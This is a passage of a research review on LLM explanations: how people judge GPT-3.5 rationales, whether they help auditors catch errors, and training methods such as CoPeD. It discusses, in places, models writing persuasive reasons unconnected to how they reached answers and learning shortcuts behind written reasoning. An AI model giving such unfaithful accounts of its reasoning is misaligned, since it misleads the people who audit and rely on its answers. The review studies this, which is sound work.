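In *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (2024), Mishra, Rahman and colleagues showed crowdworkers 250 commonsense questions, each with two explanations of the correct answer, one written by GPT-3.5 with the help of retrieved facts and the other by a crowdworker. The judges preferred GPT-3.5's explanation 67.2% of the time. They found it more informative and better at ruling out the other options, but more repetitive. Agreement between the judges was low, and the result doesn't show that people would prefer a model's reasons to an expert's.

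GPT-3.5 was given another model's answers to explain, but no information about how that model had reached them. The explanations that people preferred could therefore have been faithful only by coincidence.

Mishra and colleagues then tested what happens when GPT-3.5 also justifies wrong answers. Twenty-two employees of a research laboratory each answered 15 questions, and after each one they saw the model's answer and GPT-3.5's justification. The model was right 66% of the time for half the participants and 90% for the other half. Those who saw the less accurate model had less confidence in the justifications. They also rated the justifications less helpful, even for answers they agreed with.

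This loss of trust is reasonable, since the explainer had justified more wrong answers. The participants agreed with the less accurate model on 67% of questions and with the more accurate one on 86%, close to the models' accuracy. The justifications apparently didn't persuade many people to accept wrong answers. But the questions were about common sense and elementary science, and the participants had already committed to an answer, so a doctor reading about an unfamiliar condition would be easier to mislead.

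Mishra and colleagues also tried withholding justifications when a second model disagreed with the answer. This caught 58% of the wrong answers on one dataset and 71% on another. They warn that hiding errors this way could make people trust the system too much.

None of this shows that written reasons help auditors catch mistakes. The study had no group that saw answers without explanations. Elbakian and Carton note that people often assume a mistake is easier to spot in an explanation than in the answer alone, but they tested the quality of quotations and didn't test how auditors used them. A direct test would give two groups of auditors the same answers, show explanations to only one group, and count the errors each group caught and the correct answers each rejected.

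Explanations may help most when the auditor already knows the subject well. *From Small to Large* (2026) presents two models' explanations for the same medical question. They are equally fluent and confident but differ on one anatomical fact that decides the answer. Only a reader who knows that fact, or looks it up, can tell which model is right.

### Training on written reasons

Some exams come with explanations that experts have checked, and developers can use these to reward good reasoning. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) does this for the American law school entrance exam, whose official explanations give the reason each of the five options is right or wrong. The reward includes a point for each option on which the model's verdict matches the official one. Scores averaged 0.89 for reasoning that led to a correct answer and 0.47 for reasoning that led to an incorrect one. Some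 of this gap is automatic, because a model that chooses a wrong option has usually misjudged at least that option and the correct one. Verdicts alone therefore add little to an answer key, and the experts' main contribution is the reason for each verdict.

Expert explanations are scarce, so developers often have a large model write the reasons and train a smaller model on them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that the smaller model may learn to get the answer directly from the question, without using the reasons it writes. They designed a method, CoPeD, to prevent this.

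For each training question, GPT-3.5 writes one explanation that leads to the correct answer and one that leads to a wrong answer. The smaller model then learns two tasks:

- **Answering:** given the question, it writes the correct reasons, a statement that they are right, and the answer.
- **Correcting:** given the question, the faulty reasons and a statement that they are wrong, it writes the correct reasons.

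The total loss is (1 − α) *L*(answering) + α *L*(correcting), with α = 0.5.

CoPeD initially assumes that reasons are correct if they lead to the correct answer, which the medical studies show is often false. After an early phase of training, it therefore gives more weight to examples whose reasons seem to support the answer. If *r* is the loss on the reasons and *a* is the loss on the answer, the weight is proportional to

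exp( −(*r* + *a* + |*r* − *a*|) / τ )

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The sum in brackets is always twice the larger of the two losses, so only the larger one matters. With τ = 1, an example with losses of 0.5 and 0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with losses of 0.2 and 1.0. However, the loss on the answer is also low when the model can guess the answer from the question alone. The weights can therefore favour the very shortcut that CoPeD is supposed to remove.

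Xie and colleagues trained two small models on a set of reasoning problems and tested them on similar problems and on four other collections. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of CoPeD with that of ordinary training on written reasons and of CasCoD, an earlier method that splits the learning into two steps. The last column gives the average over the four other collections.

| Model and training | Similar problems | Other collections |
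|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, ordinary | 58.5 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CasCoD | 60.2 | 47.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, CoPeD | 69.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B, CasCoD | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CoPeD | 75.2 | 57.7 |

CoPeD clearly beats ordinary training. It beats CasCoD mostly on problems like those in training, where a shortcut would still work. On the other collections, it does slightly better than CasCoD with LLaMA2 and slightly worse with Mistral.

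Xie and colleagues measured faithfulness by asking language models whether the trained model's written reasons supported its answer. This tests whether the reasons and the answer are consistent, not whether the model used the reasons to reach the answer. A model that chose its answer first, then wrote convincing reasons for it, would pass. A better test would change a decisive step in the written reasons, let the model continue from there, and check whether its answer changes accordingly.
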